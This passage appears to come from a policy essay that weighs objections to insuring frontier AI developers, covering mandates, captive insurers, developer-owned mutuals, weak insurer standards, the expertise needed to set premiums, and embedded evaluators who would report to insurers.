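A mandate could shut small companies out of the market. Trout would apply it only at the frontier and could let the required cover rise with a developer's activity. Trout also argues that banning captives would help smaller developers, because insurers might not offer them cover if the largest developers insured themselves. These measures suit companies building ordinary products, but are less suited to a small developer with a dangerous model, which would need a lot of cover relative to its revenue. A mutual run by the largest developers might also refuse to admit a rival. If the law required membership, it would have to guarantee entry to any developer that met published standards.

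Critics also fear that insurers would set weak standards or lobby against stronger liability. Weil points to US car insurers, which fund ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers gain little from that feature, but insurers pay when their clients injure someone. Trout adds that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers influenced them. The car example is encouraging, but car insurers face constant claims. Developers who jointly owned their insurer and had never seen a catastrophe could easily agree to be lenient with one another.

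Private oversight might also leave the government without the expertise to regulate AI directly. Trout acknowledges this risk but notes that insurers have sometimes tested safety measures that the law later required, such as airbags, and that the threat of regulation can keep private standards strict. Trout's earlier paper on nuclear insurance did not claim that insurance could fully replace regulation. Lawmakers can avoid the worst of this problem by keeping insured or certified developers subject to other rules.

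The hardest objection to answer is that few people know enough to set the premium, and most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have lent staff to inspect one another's plants. That would bring in expertise, but the engineers would be judging their own employers or direct competitors. Trout also replies that a government agency would face the same shortage, which is true but doesn't make the mutual's premiums any more trustworthy.

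Embedded evaluators might help more. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei originally proposed giving them access similar to an employee's. If a law let them report to insurers, an underwriter could check whether safeguards were in place without relying on the developer's word. The underwriter would still have to guess how often those safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe.
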